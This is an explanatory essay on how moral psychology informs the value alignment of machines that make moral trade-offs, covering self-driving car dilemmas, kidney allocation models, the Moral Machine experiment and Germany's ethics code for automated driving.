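# Teaching Machines Human Moral Trade-offs: The Value Alignment Problem in Moral Psychology

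## Why machines that make moral trade-offs need to know what people want

A self-driving car is travelling between a cyclist on its left and a truck on its right. Keeping to the right of its lane gives the cyclist more room but slightly raises the risk of a collision for the car's passenger and the truck driver. Keeping to the left puts more of the risk on the cyclist, so no position in the lane is best for all three people. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, use this case to argue that such a car redistributes safety with every manoeuvre, not only in the rare moment before a crash.

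A moral trade-off is a choice in which serving one person, group or value means serving another less well. Self-driving cars make such choices, and so do programs that match kidney donors with patients or take down posts on social media. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have been asking people how machines should make these choices and trying to turn the answers into something a machine can follow.

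The shift in risk on any single trip is too small to notice. But Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that it would show up in the statistics once thousands of cars had driven millions of miles. They imagine one model of car whose accidents kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another with a ratio of one to seven. They ask whether buyers would rush to buy the second car and whether regulators should step in. Regulators have faced a similar question before, and many banned bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, because the bars did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other cars.

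*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares two settings of a car's motion planner, the program that picks the car's path. One setting counts only the risk to the car itself, and the other counts the risk to everybody on the road. Counting everybody cut the risk cost to other road users by between 8.4 and 22.3 percent and slightly increased the car's own. Engineers can build either version, but engineering alone can't settle how much extra risk a passenger should carry for a stranger.

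### Machines that err and machines that choose

Bonnefon and colleagues call a machine that has to resolve moral dilemmas an explicit moral machine, whether resolving them is its main job or they arise while it does something else. An implicit moral machine faces no dilemma, but its mistakes have moral consequences, as when a program that screens for skin cancer misses a tumour. Better performance is most of what people want from an implicit machine, but it doesn't remove the dilemmas an explicit machine faces. A car that detects every cyclist perfectly still has to choose how much room to give them. Self-driving cars are both kinds of machine, since they can crash by mistake and they also distribute risk when everything works.

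The terms "implicit" and "explicit" ethical agent come from the philosopher James Moor, though psychologists use them more loosely than he did. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor reserved "implicit" for machines with ethical considerations designed into them, such as a plane that warns its pilot when the ground is near. He called a machine that merely has good or bad effects an "ethical impact agent", and counted a digital watch as one. His explicit agents could identify what is ethically relevant in many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. In 2009, he thought sophisticated ones were still science fiction. The car in its lane needs only some rule, perhaps a single number, for weighing the cyclist's safety against the passenger's.

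In some dilemmas, two principles conflict. A program that moderates online posts, for example, has to weigh free speech against the duty to suppress harmful content. Lists of principles for AI are common, but Bonnefon and colleagues note that guidance on what to do when two principles conflict is rare, partly because dignity and privacy are hard to quantify. Psychologists have mostly studied the other kind of dilemma, in which a machine distributes something scarce, such as kidneys or road safety, and people with lower priority lose out.

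*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) offers several possible reasons for leaving moral decisions to a machine. A car may have to act faster than anyone could consult a human. Other decisions, like which advertisement to show, are too trivial individually to bother a person with, even if they add up to something morally serious. Sometimes the moral choice also involves a computation that people can't do. In kidney exchange, for example, the program has to search a large pool of patients and incompatible donors for workable swaps.

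### Aligned with what?

If machines are going to make these choices, somebody has to supply the priorities. This is part of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine act in accordance with human goals and values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces this concern, which is older than its name, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt needs to be certain that its goal is the one they actually want.

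Bonnefon and colleagues split the value alignment problem for explicit moral machines into two tasks. The first is to find out what human goals and priorities are, which is a job for moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments. The second is to find a way to teach those goals and priorities to the machine, which is a job for computer scientists.

"Human goals and priorities" is an ambiguous phrase, though. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI, has distinguished six things that a machine could align with, and they can conflict even when only one person gives the orders. Suppose a passenger who is late for a train tells the car to get to the station as fast as it can, and the route leads past the cyclist and the truck.

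| The car follows the passenger's… | What that means | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|
| instructions | what the passenger literally said | Drive as fast as the engine allows and pass the cyclist with whatever gap costs least time |
| intentions | what the passenger meant | Hurry, but without hitting anyone or breaking the speed limit |
| revealed preferences | what the passenger's past behaviour suggests | Squeeze past, because this passenger always squeezed past cyclists when driving |
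| ideal preferences | what the passenger would want if rational and well informed | Leave more room, if the passenger would want that on learning that a close pass saves two seconds |
| interests | what is best for the passenger | Slow down and stay clear of the truck, even if this leaves the cyclist less room |
| values | what the car morally ought to do, as the passenger or society sees it | Give the cyclist a fair margin, even at some cost in time and safety to the passenger |

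Each target fixes a fault in an earlier one but has faults of its own. Following people's intentions avoids the absurd results of obeying instructions literally, but people can intend harm. Past behaviour is easy to observe, but it includes bad habits, and it is a poor guide to emergencies because people seldom face them. Better information doesn't make people kinder. A passenger who knows what a close pass does to a cyclist may still not care. Even a complete account of everyone's interests doesn't settle how to trade one person's against another's, which is the difficulty in the lane example.

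Gabriel favours aligning machines with values, but grants that in practice they can align only with people's beliefs about value. He warns that people can be mistaken about what is right, so research that records what they believe or choose doesn't by itself establish what a machine ought to do. He also doubts that finding the one true moral theory would help much, since reasonable people would still disagree with it. In his view, a society needs a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral outlooks can each accept.

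### Whom to ask, how to ask, and what to do with the answers

Bonnefon and colleagues organise the psychologists' part of the work around three questions: who to ask, how to ask, and what to do with the answers.

The stakeholders in a machine's moral trade-offs include ethicists, the engineers and companies that build the machine, the laypeople who will use it, and those who will merely be near it. Ethicists have thought about these problems the longest, but they have biases like everyone else and disagree with one another. The engineers and companies know best what the machines can do. But car makers are reluctant to say in public whom a car should protect, because any answer will alienate either their customers or everybody else, and industry experts are more inclined than the general population to save the passenger. How much weight each group should get is a moral question, and Bonnefon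 and colleagues say psychology can't answer it.

Psychologists have expertise in elicitation, which means getting people to reveal or state their preferences. The design of the task can change the result. The first difficulty is the number of possible scenarios. A self-driving car's decision might depend on how many people are in danger, how old they are, how they are travelling, whether they are on the road or the pavement, and other factors, and each one multiplies the combinations. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable crashes, covered nine such priorities. This produced millions of possible scenarios, which the researchers could explore only because the experiment went viral.

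People can also give different answers depending on whether they are asked what the car should do, which car they would like to ride in, or what they would want if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Some researchers instead put people in a virtual car and watch how they steer. In Gabriel's terms, these methods measure different things. The first question is aimed at values, the second tends to draw out self-interest, and the simulator records revealed preferences, so two such studies can disagree without either being wrong.

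Nobody wants to base the rules on public preferences alone, but people disagree about whether those preferences should count at all. Bonnefon and colleagues think it is promising to consider both how much experts agree and how much laypeople agree. If the experts agree and the public is divided, a regulator should probably follow the experts and explain why. If the experts agree and the public firmly takes the opposite view, the case is harder, though psychologists may be able to show that the public view rests on bias. If the experts are reasonably divided and the public agrees, the public view might break the tie, provided that it holds up when the question is asked in different ways and is not simply the majority's prejudice.

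Public agreement of that sort may exist for ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how traffic risks should be distributed, and found very similar preferences across cultures. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident, even though that rule sounds neutral and purely technical.

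### The ethical opt-out

The best-known argument for considering laypeople's moral views, rather than leaving the matter to people who have studied it, is about consequences. Laypeople are mostly untrained in ethics and often know little about the machines in question, but they can refuse to use or allow a machine because they reject the moral priorities it follows. Bonnefon and colleagues call this refusal the ethical opt-out.

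1. Self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers can prevent many deaths, but only if people use them.
2. Nobody has to buy one.
3. Suppose that ethicists agreed that the car should always take the action that does least harm overall, even when this endangers its own passenger.
4. Buyers might dislike that possibility so much that they keep driving themselves.
5. The deaths that the cars would have prevented then happen anyway, and the rule that looked best on paper has saved nobody.

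So anyone who wants the benefits of these machines has to find out which rules people will accept. This would be true even if laypeople were wrong about every ethical question, as long as they could reject the machines.

The whole argument depends on the fourth step, which is an empirical claim. Bonnefon and colleagues report that consumers name the choice between passengers and other road users as one of the top issues that will decide whether they adopt the cars. What people say will matter to them is weaker evidence than what they buy. But the argument can hold even if only some people refuse, because a modest number of refusals can cancel a modest moral improvement. If a rule prevents 10 percent more deaths per car but puts off 20 percent of buyers, it prevents about 12 percent fewer deaths in total.

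People can opt out of other systems too. Those who dislike how a program allocates organs can decline to register as donors, and American voters can elect judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms. But nobody asks the cyclist for permission before a self-driving car pulls up alongside, and a patient who needs a kidney can hardly boycott the system that provides it. On its own, the argument from opting out gives the most influence to the people who can most easily refuse. The case for consulting the cyclist therefore needs a different basis. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that people should have a voice when cars they never chose put them at risk.

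If ethicists did reach agreement, perhaps the right response to public resistance would be to educate the public. Societies don't usually drop a sound safety rule just because it is unpopular. They explain it or nudge people towards it, and opinion sometimes follows. Bonnefon and colleagues consider this objection without taking a side. They reply that a government needs to know what people find acceptable whether it wants to move the rules towards public opinion or change people's minds.

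The reply works, but it gives a reason only to study the public's preferences, not to obey them. The two governments also need somewhat different studies. A government that wants to accommodate people may only need to know which option they choose, while one that wants to persuade them benefits greatly from knowing why they choose it and how firmly. The most common method in this field records neither directly.

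### From choices to weights

In pairwise comparison, researchers show a person two options and ask them to choose one. Researchers like this method because choosing comes naturally. Few people could say what a year of life is worth compared with a dependent child or parent, but most can choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. For example, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described fictional patients by features such as the years of life each would gain from a transplant and the number of dependents each had.

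To get from choices to priorities, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and makes the chance of choosing an option depend on the difference between the scores. In the version that Boerstler and colleagues use, a patient's score is a weighted sum. Each feature has a weight, and the score $s$ adds up the features multiplied by their weights. The probability that a person picks patient A over patient B is then

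$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718… When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, it climbs towards one.

In an invented example, each year of life gained has a weight of 0.05 and each dependent has a weight of 0.3. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B, and B has 2 more dependents than A. They are otherwise the same, so the other terms cancel out. A's extra years are worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and B's extra dependents are worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so A's score minus B's is −0.1. The formula gives 1/(1 + $e^{0.1}$), or about 0.475, which means the model predicts that A gets the kidney about 47.5 percent of the time. If A gained 12 more years than B instead of 10, the model would predict an even split.

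In a real study, researchers work backwards from people's choices to the scores that fit them best. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 judgments on each pair. People pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The model is the same, but they replace each score with a positive strength, equal to $e$ raised to the score. The chance of choosing a over b is then a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If a's strength is 1.00, the best fit gives b 0.57 and c 0.40. These strengths predict 64, 71 and 59 choices out of 100, which is close but not exact, because two adjustable numbers can't match these three results perfectly.

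Doubling all three strengths would leave every prediction unchanged, because only their ratios matter. In the invented example, the ratio of the weights shows that one dependent counts for as much as six years of life. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently people choose. If both weights were ten times larger, a dependent would still be worth six years, but the difference between the patients would become −1 and A's chance would fall to about 27 percent.

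A patient's score reflects how often people choose that patient, not how much the choice matters morally. If one patient's score is four times another's, people choose the first patient four times out of five. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important, since nearly everyone might prefer that patient for a reason they all consider slight. Freedman and colleagues warn against reading their results as a measure of moral importance.

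A weight can also misdescribe how a person decides. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study of kidney choices that set life expectancy against dependents, describes a possible participant who gives kidneys only to patients expected to live more than 10 years and otherwise chooses at random. A weighted sum treats an increase from 8 years to 13 the same as one from 20 to 25, but only the first matters to this participant. The model will still produce a weight for life expectancy, but that weight won't show the cutoff.

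The 47.5 percent could describe one person who is nearly torn and leans towards B on slightly more days than not. It could equally describe a population in which 47.5 percent of people are certain that A should have the kidney and the rest are just as certain about B. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) raises this problem about pooling everyone's answers into a single set of scores. An algorithm that ranks patients by pooled scores will always favour the higher-scored patient, however many respondents preferred the other one, so B wins every time in the invented example. For a single case this may be unavoidable, because there is one kidney and two patients. Over a thousand such pairs, always choosing B is a decision that someone has made, because an algorithm could also give the kidney to the patient like A in 475 of them.

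## Self-driving cars: the Moral Machine experiment

The worry that people won't buy a car that might sacrifice them comes from six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015). Between June and November 2015, respondents answered questions about a car that must either run over pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. *Science* published the results in 2016.

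Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, the average approval rate was 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one.

The third survey asked people to imagine riding in a self-driving car with a family member and to rate how likely they would be to buy it, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would kill them both to save a larger number of pedestrians, and 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. The 19 can't be compared directly with the 76 percent approval, because it is a rating of likelihood rather than a share of buyers, and it came from different people. The fourth survey allows a cleaner comparison because each person divided 100 points among several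 ways of programming a car on three separate questions. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for how moral it was, 50 for how comfortable people were with others having it, and 33 for their own purchase.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by choosing selfishly but everyone does worse if everyone chooses that way. Most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, so they would be safest overall if every car minimised deaths. But a buyer's own car doesn't protect them while they are walking, so choosing the self-sacrificing model only reduces their protection inside the car. If every buyer reasons this way, they all choose cars that prioritise their passengers, and more people die.

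Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, as when they require vaccination before a child starts school, but here compulsion might backfire. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when it would save ten lives. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a regulation to 21 with it. The regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by keeping human drivers on the road for longer. Respondents were paid 25 cents each and couldn't yet buy the cars, so the surveys are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it would be among actual buyers. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that attitudes to such a new issue might not last.

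### How the Moral Machine built a dilemma

Those surveys varied one or two things at a time. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wanted to vary nine and to compare countries. They opened a public website in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it.

A visitor to the Moral Machine website saw two pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes. In one the car stayed on course, and in the other it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of characters and spared the other. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the outcomes.

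Six of the nine factors concerned the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer of them, women or men, young or old, fit or less fit, and of higher or lower social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car stayed or swerved, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one completely random. The website built a dilemma about gender like this:

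1. It drew a number from one to five, say two.
2. It drew that many matched pairs of characters, say a girl with a boy and a female doctor with a male doctor.
3. It put the female characters in one group and the male characters in the other.
4. It chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and what the traffic lights showed, if there were any.

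Awad and colleagues count 25,594,686 possible dilemmas across all six character factors, excluding the completely random ones. For gender, seven female characters had a male counterpart, which gives 7 possible line-ups with one pair, 28 with two, 84 with three, 210 with four and 462 with five, or 791 in all. Step 4 adds two options for who dies if the car does nothing, three for who is in the car and three for the lights, which multiplies the total by 18 to give 14,238 dilemmas about gender alone. The dilemmas about saving more or fewer lives are far more numerous, because the extra characters could be any mixture of all 20.

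The 39.61 million decisions came to only about one and a half per dilemma, so the researchers averaged over dilemmas instead of studying them individually. A much smaller sample would have been enough for a worldwide average, but they needed a very large one to compare countries. Recruiting a representative sample in each of at least a hundred countries would have been close to impossible, so they built an online game that people would want to play and pass on. At the end of a session, visitors saw which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with everybody else's, and they could share the result with friends. The drawback of recruiting this way was that the participants selected themselves.

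### Reading the average marginal component effect

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies many features of the options at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The estimate for each feature is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, in its simplest form, it is

$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{\text{young groups spared}}{\text{all young groups}} - \frac{\text{elderly groups spared}}{\text{all elderly groups}}$$

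The effect for age was 0.49, which is the difference between how often people spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one. Every dilemma about age had one younger and one older group, and exactly one of them survived, so the two shares add up to one. People therefore spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. An effect of zero would mean an even split, and an effect of one would mean that everybody always spared the young. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, so people preferred it to swerving by about 53 to 47.

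Random assignment makes this simple subtraction work. Young groups were in the car, or in its path, as often as old groups were, so the effects of position cancel out over many dilemmas. The researchers adjusted for uneven parts of the design. For instance, dilemmas without traffic lights came up more often than the rest, so the researchers gave them less weight in the average. They estimated the effect of obeying the law using only dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crossed legally and the other illegally.

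The AMCE needs fewer assumptions than the Bradley–Terry model because it doesn't depend on a formula for how people combine features into a score, but it is also less informative. The dilemmas about age used groups of the same size, and those about numbers compared a group with a copy of itself plus extra characters. People could therefore face a choice between one child and three pensioners only in the one random dilemma in each session. The results show that people care about both age and numbers, but they don't show how much of one people would trade for the other. The kidney weights did show this for dependents and years of life.

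The sizes of the effects also depend on the design. If half of the dilemmas about age had put young people on both sides, or old people on both sides, age couldn't have decided those dilemmas, and its effect would have dropped from 0.49 to about 0.25 without anybody changing their mind. Awad and colleagues added some dilemmas like these late in the experiment but excluded them from the main results. They expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve five of the nine effects and increase three others. The 0.49 therefore describes how people chose in this particular game, and nobody should program it into a car as the moral weight of youth.

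### What people chose, and where

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also clearly favoured pedestrians crossing legally. Their preferences for women, fit people, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course were weak. People most often spared babies, girls, boys and pregnant women. A girl's chance of survival was 0.15 higher than an adult's. People spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

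Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits made much difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. For example, men also favoured female characters, though less strongly than women did.

Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used a program to join those with the most similar nine effects into larger and larger groups, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places that France has influenced. The preference for the young was much weaker in Eastern countries than in the others, and stronger in Southern countries.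 Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

The project's website publishes scores for individual countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, a paper on robots run by AI models, uses four of them.

| Country | Cluster | Sparing more lives | Sparing the young | Sparing higher status |
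|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Western | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Mexico | Southern | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| China | Eastern | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | Eastern | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

As *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains, these scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, among 117 countries. Japan's 0.00 means that visitors to the site from Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, not that they were indifferent to how many people died.

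Some of the variation between countries follows known cultural and economic differences. Countries whose answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes, were further from those of the United States also tended to have visitors whose choices differed more from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Visitors from more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more lives. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries treated executives and homeless people more unequally.

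Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. This is partly justified, because random answers wouldn't correlate with income or inequality. But a sample can rank countries correctly and still misrepresent the preferences in each one. Most visitors who gave their details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, eight of the nine effects kept their direction and order. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who chose to take part and people with the same demographics who didn't.

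Estimates for the countries with the smallest samples are imprecise. If 101 people in a country each complete one session, they judge about 200 dilemmas on age, enough to estimate the effect of age in that country only to within about 0.12. Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

Other researchers have still used the data, some to build models that vote on new dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, against the nine human effects.

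### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that a feature, such as a person's sex, should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020) offered this option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, taking one feature at a time. About half the participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally.

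When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent chose women, but when equal treatment was added as a third option, 97.9 percent chose that. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer lives.

Both results can be true of the same people. Someone who has to choose between two victims, knowing only that one is a man and the other a woman, may fall back on a convention such as "women first" while believing that no car should apply it. This would also explain why the preference for women was so weak in the Moral Machine, where the traffic lights and the car's course gave people other reasons to choose. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist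 cars.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the options in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. The first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, although Bigman and Gray could have described the third just as accurately as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording did matter. Yet 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8 percent fitness and 84.7 percent status. The big change was that 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

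Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after a session, where they used nine sliders to set how much each factor should count. The middle of a slider meant no preference. More than half a million people moved at least one slider.

| Factor | Moral Machine, forced choices | Moral Machine, most common slider answer | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
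|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans, strongly | Humans | Not asked |
| More or fewer lives | More, strongly | More | More |
| Young or old | Young, strongly | Young | Equal (about 80%) |
| Lawful or unlawful | Lawful, fairly strongly | Lawful | Equal, but lawful after rewording |
| Higher or lower status | Higher | Equal | Equal |
| Fit or less fit | Fit, weakly | Equal | Equal |
| Women or men | Women, weakly | Equal | Equal (97.9%) |
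| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, weakly | Equal | Equal |
| Stay or swerve | Stay, weakly | Equal | Equal |

When people can say that a feature shouldn't count, the two teams' results agree on most of the features in the table. Awad and colleagues concede that status is a clear case where their forced-choice questions measured a bias that people reject when asked directly. The main disagreement is about age, which matters for policy because Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by age.

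Neither method settles the question. The website estimated each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating them, although the pattern was the same among those who moved the slider in question. Bigman and Gray had the more representative sample, but "treat equally" is an attractive phrase that is easier to endorse than to carry out, because the car still has to hit somebody. They reply that the car can decide by features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred a car that did this to one that also considered age, gender and status. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that many people don't yet have a settled view for either method to find.

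### Perspective, risk and virtual reality

Visitors to the Moral Machine were asked to judge as onlookers. In some of the other studies that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people answer as passengers or from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who in the scene they will be. Their answers might differ because self-interest can favour different cars. If a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, the passenger is certain to die in a car that minimises deaths and certain to live in one that protects its passengers. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the eleven has a 1 in 11 chance of dying with the first car and a 10 in 11 chance with the second. Self-interest therefore favours the protective car for people who know they are the passenger, and the car that minimises deaths for people who don't know who they will be.

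The Moral Machine also made its dilemmas artificially certain. Every character in the car's path was sure to die, and each one's identity, such as child or executive, was known, whereas real driving involves small probabilities. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether a car should minimise only the probability of an accident or also consider how severe it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving closer to a truck carries a 3 in a million chance of a collision causing 1 unit of harm, while driving closer to a cyclist carries a 2 in a million chance of one causing 4 units. A car that minimises only the probability of an accident would move towards the cyclist, but one that minimises probability multiplied by harm would move towards the truck, because that product is 3 millionths of a unit near the truck and 8 millionths near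 the cyclist.

Krügel and Uhl later found agreement across cultures in an eight-country study where people adjusted a car's position in its lane, whereas countries in the Moral Machine experiment fell into three clusters. One possible reason is that the lane task left out age and status, which are among the factors cultures disagree about.

Uncertainty may also make people favour a default response. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study in *Risk Analysis* whose title reports "a preference for defaults in moral judgments under risk and uncertainty". In the Moral Machine, where nothing was uncertain, the preference for staying on course was the weakest of all. Perhaps people see less reason to swerve when they can't be sure swerving will help.

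In all these studies, people say what a car should do, whereas in virtual-car studies they steer one themselves. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) found that drivers' choices mostly fitted the rule of doing the least harm overall, which most people in the 2015 surveys also called moral. This is some evidence that the survey answers were more than just talk. But no one's life is at risk in a simulator, and the way people act as drivers may not be how they want a manufacturer to program a million cars.

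### The dispute over stylised dilemmas

A more basic criticism is that the scenario is far-fetched. Critics ask why the car was going so fast near a crossing, and why it can only stay on course or swerve. The scenario descends from the trolley problem, which has drawn the same complaint. In that philosophers' puzzle, one must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, a news report on the experiment, called the dilemma "thankfully rare" in its starkest form.

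Awad and colleagues reply that somebody has to choose a rule in advance, however rare the case is. In their chapter on the ethical opt-out, Bonnefon and colleagues go further and argue that the dilemma is a model, which people should take seriously but not literally. It shows a trade-off that otherwise appears only in accident statistics. They imagine two car designs with passenger-to-pedestrian death ratios of one to two and one to seven. If each design is involved in 24 deaths, the first kills 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the second kills 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians. The second design shifts five deaths from passengers to pedestrians, though perhaps no single car ever faced a choice between two certain victims. Few people could spot this shift in the software, but anyone can understand a picture of a car that must hit one person or another.

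This is a good defence of asking whether passengers or pedestrians should bear more of the risk. It works less well for the Moral Machine's questions about executives and athletes, since a car that can't recognise an executive makes no such trade-off, even statistically. The defence also assumes that the answers people give when death is certain carry over to small risks, which Krügel and Uhl's results give some reason to doubt.

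Publicity about deadly dilemmas might also turn people against cars that would make them safer, because people overestimate dangers that come to mind easily or frighten them. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 369 Americans. Half read three dilemmas before answering four questions about self-driving cars, and the other half answered the questions first. In the main analysis, which covered the 264 people who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them made no detectable difference to how excited or afraid people were, how safe they expected the cars to be, or how likely they were to buy one.

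With 132 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The evidence for no effect was weakest for excitement, where the data favoured it by only about 2 to 1, and people who had read the dilemmas first were slightly less excited. Reading three short dilemmas in a questionnaire is also a much weaker exposure than seeing news coverage of a real death. People who already knew about the dilemmas were, if anything, more positive about the cars, but they also liked technology more, and the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers took that into account. The 2015 surveys had found a large drop in willingness to buy, but those respondents were reacting to a particular solution, a law requiring the car to sacrifice them.

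## Germany's rules for automated driving: when experts and the public disagree

In July 2016, a month after the Moral Machine website opened, Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Luetge (2017), a professor of business ethics and one of the commission's 14 members, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that few countries, if any, had asked a broad group of independent experts for an ethics code before regulating automated cars. The commission published 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the year before the Moral Machine's results came out.

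Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included two law professors, a retired federal prosecutor, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, several scientists and the chairman of the national federation of consumer organisations. Two were senior executives at Daimler and Volkswagen, and another was president of the ADAC, Germany's motoring club. No member represented an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians. The commission held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts at a separate meeting, and went for test drives.

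### Victims, numbers and passengers

Some of the rules match what most people chose in the Moral Machine. For example, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. But when an accident is unavoidable, the commission strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

The same rule forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. Yet under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciles these statements by considering whether the victims can be identified when the decision is made. In 2006, the Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state would have been using the innocent people on board merely as a means of saving others.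 Those passengers were identifiable, whereas nobody knows who a car's victims will be when a programmer writes its software. If the software lowers everybody's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the people who later die. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who could not have been identified beforehand.

In an invented example, one way of programming cars gives every road user a 30 in a million chance of dying each year, and another gives everyone a 20 in a million chance. Everyone has a reason to prefer the second. But suppose the second program instead lowers the risk to pedestrians from 30 to 10 in a million and raises the risk to drivers from 30 to 35. If the groups are the same size, fewer people die overall, but the program is not in the drivers' interest. The commission's argument therefore supports reducing the number of victims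 only when the benefit is spread evenly.

The commission's members did not reach full consensus on what a car should do when everyone it might hit is already in danger. For example, a skidding car might be heading for four pedestrians and able to steer just enough to hit either one of them or the other three. Steering towards the one would not endanger a bystander. The commission thought it would seem reasonable to require the fewest deaths in such situations, but it recommended further study.

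Bonnefon and colleagues describe the split differently, as a failure to agree on whether a car should save its passengers or other road users. The commission did take a position on that question, though not a very clear one. It held that nobody can oblige a car's user to die for others, so self-protection does not automatically come second. It also held that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. One of its examples shows how hard it is to apply both principles. A car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead, and the only way to avoid them is to drive over the cliff. The first principle seems to protect the passenger, while the second seems to protect the children. The commission used this example to ask whether a programmer should make such a choice at all, and concluded that nobody could program a choice between lives in a way that was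 ethically beyond question.

### From the rules to the law

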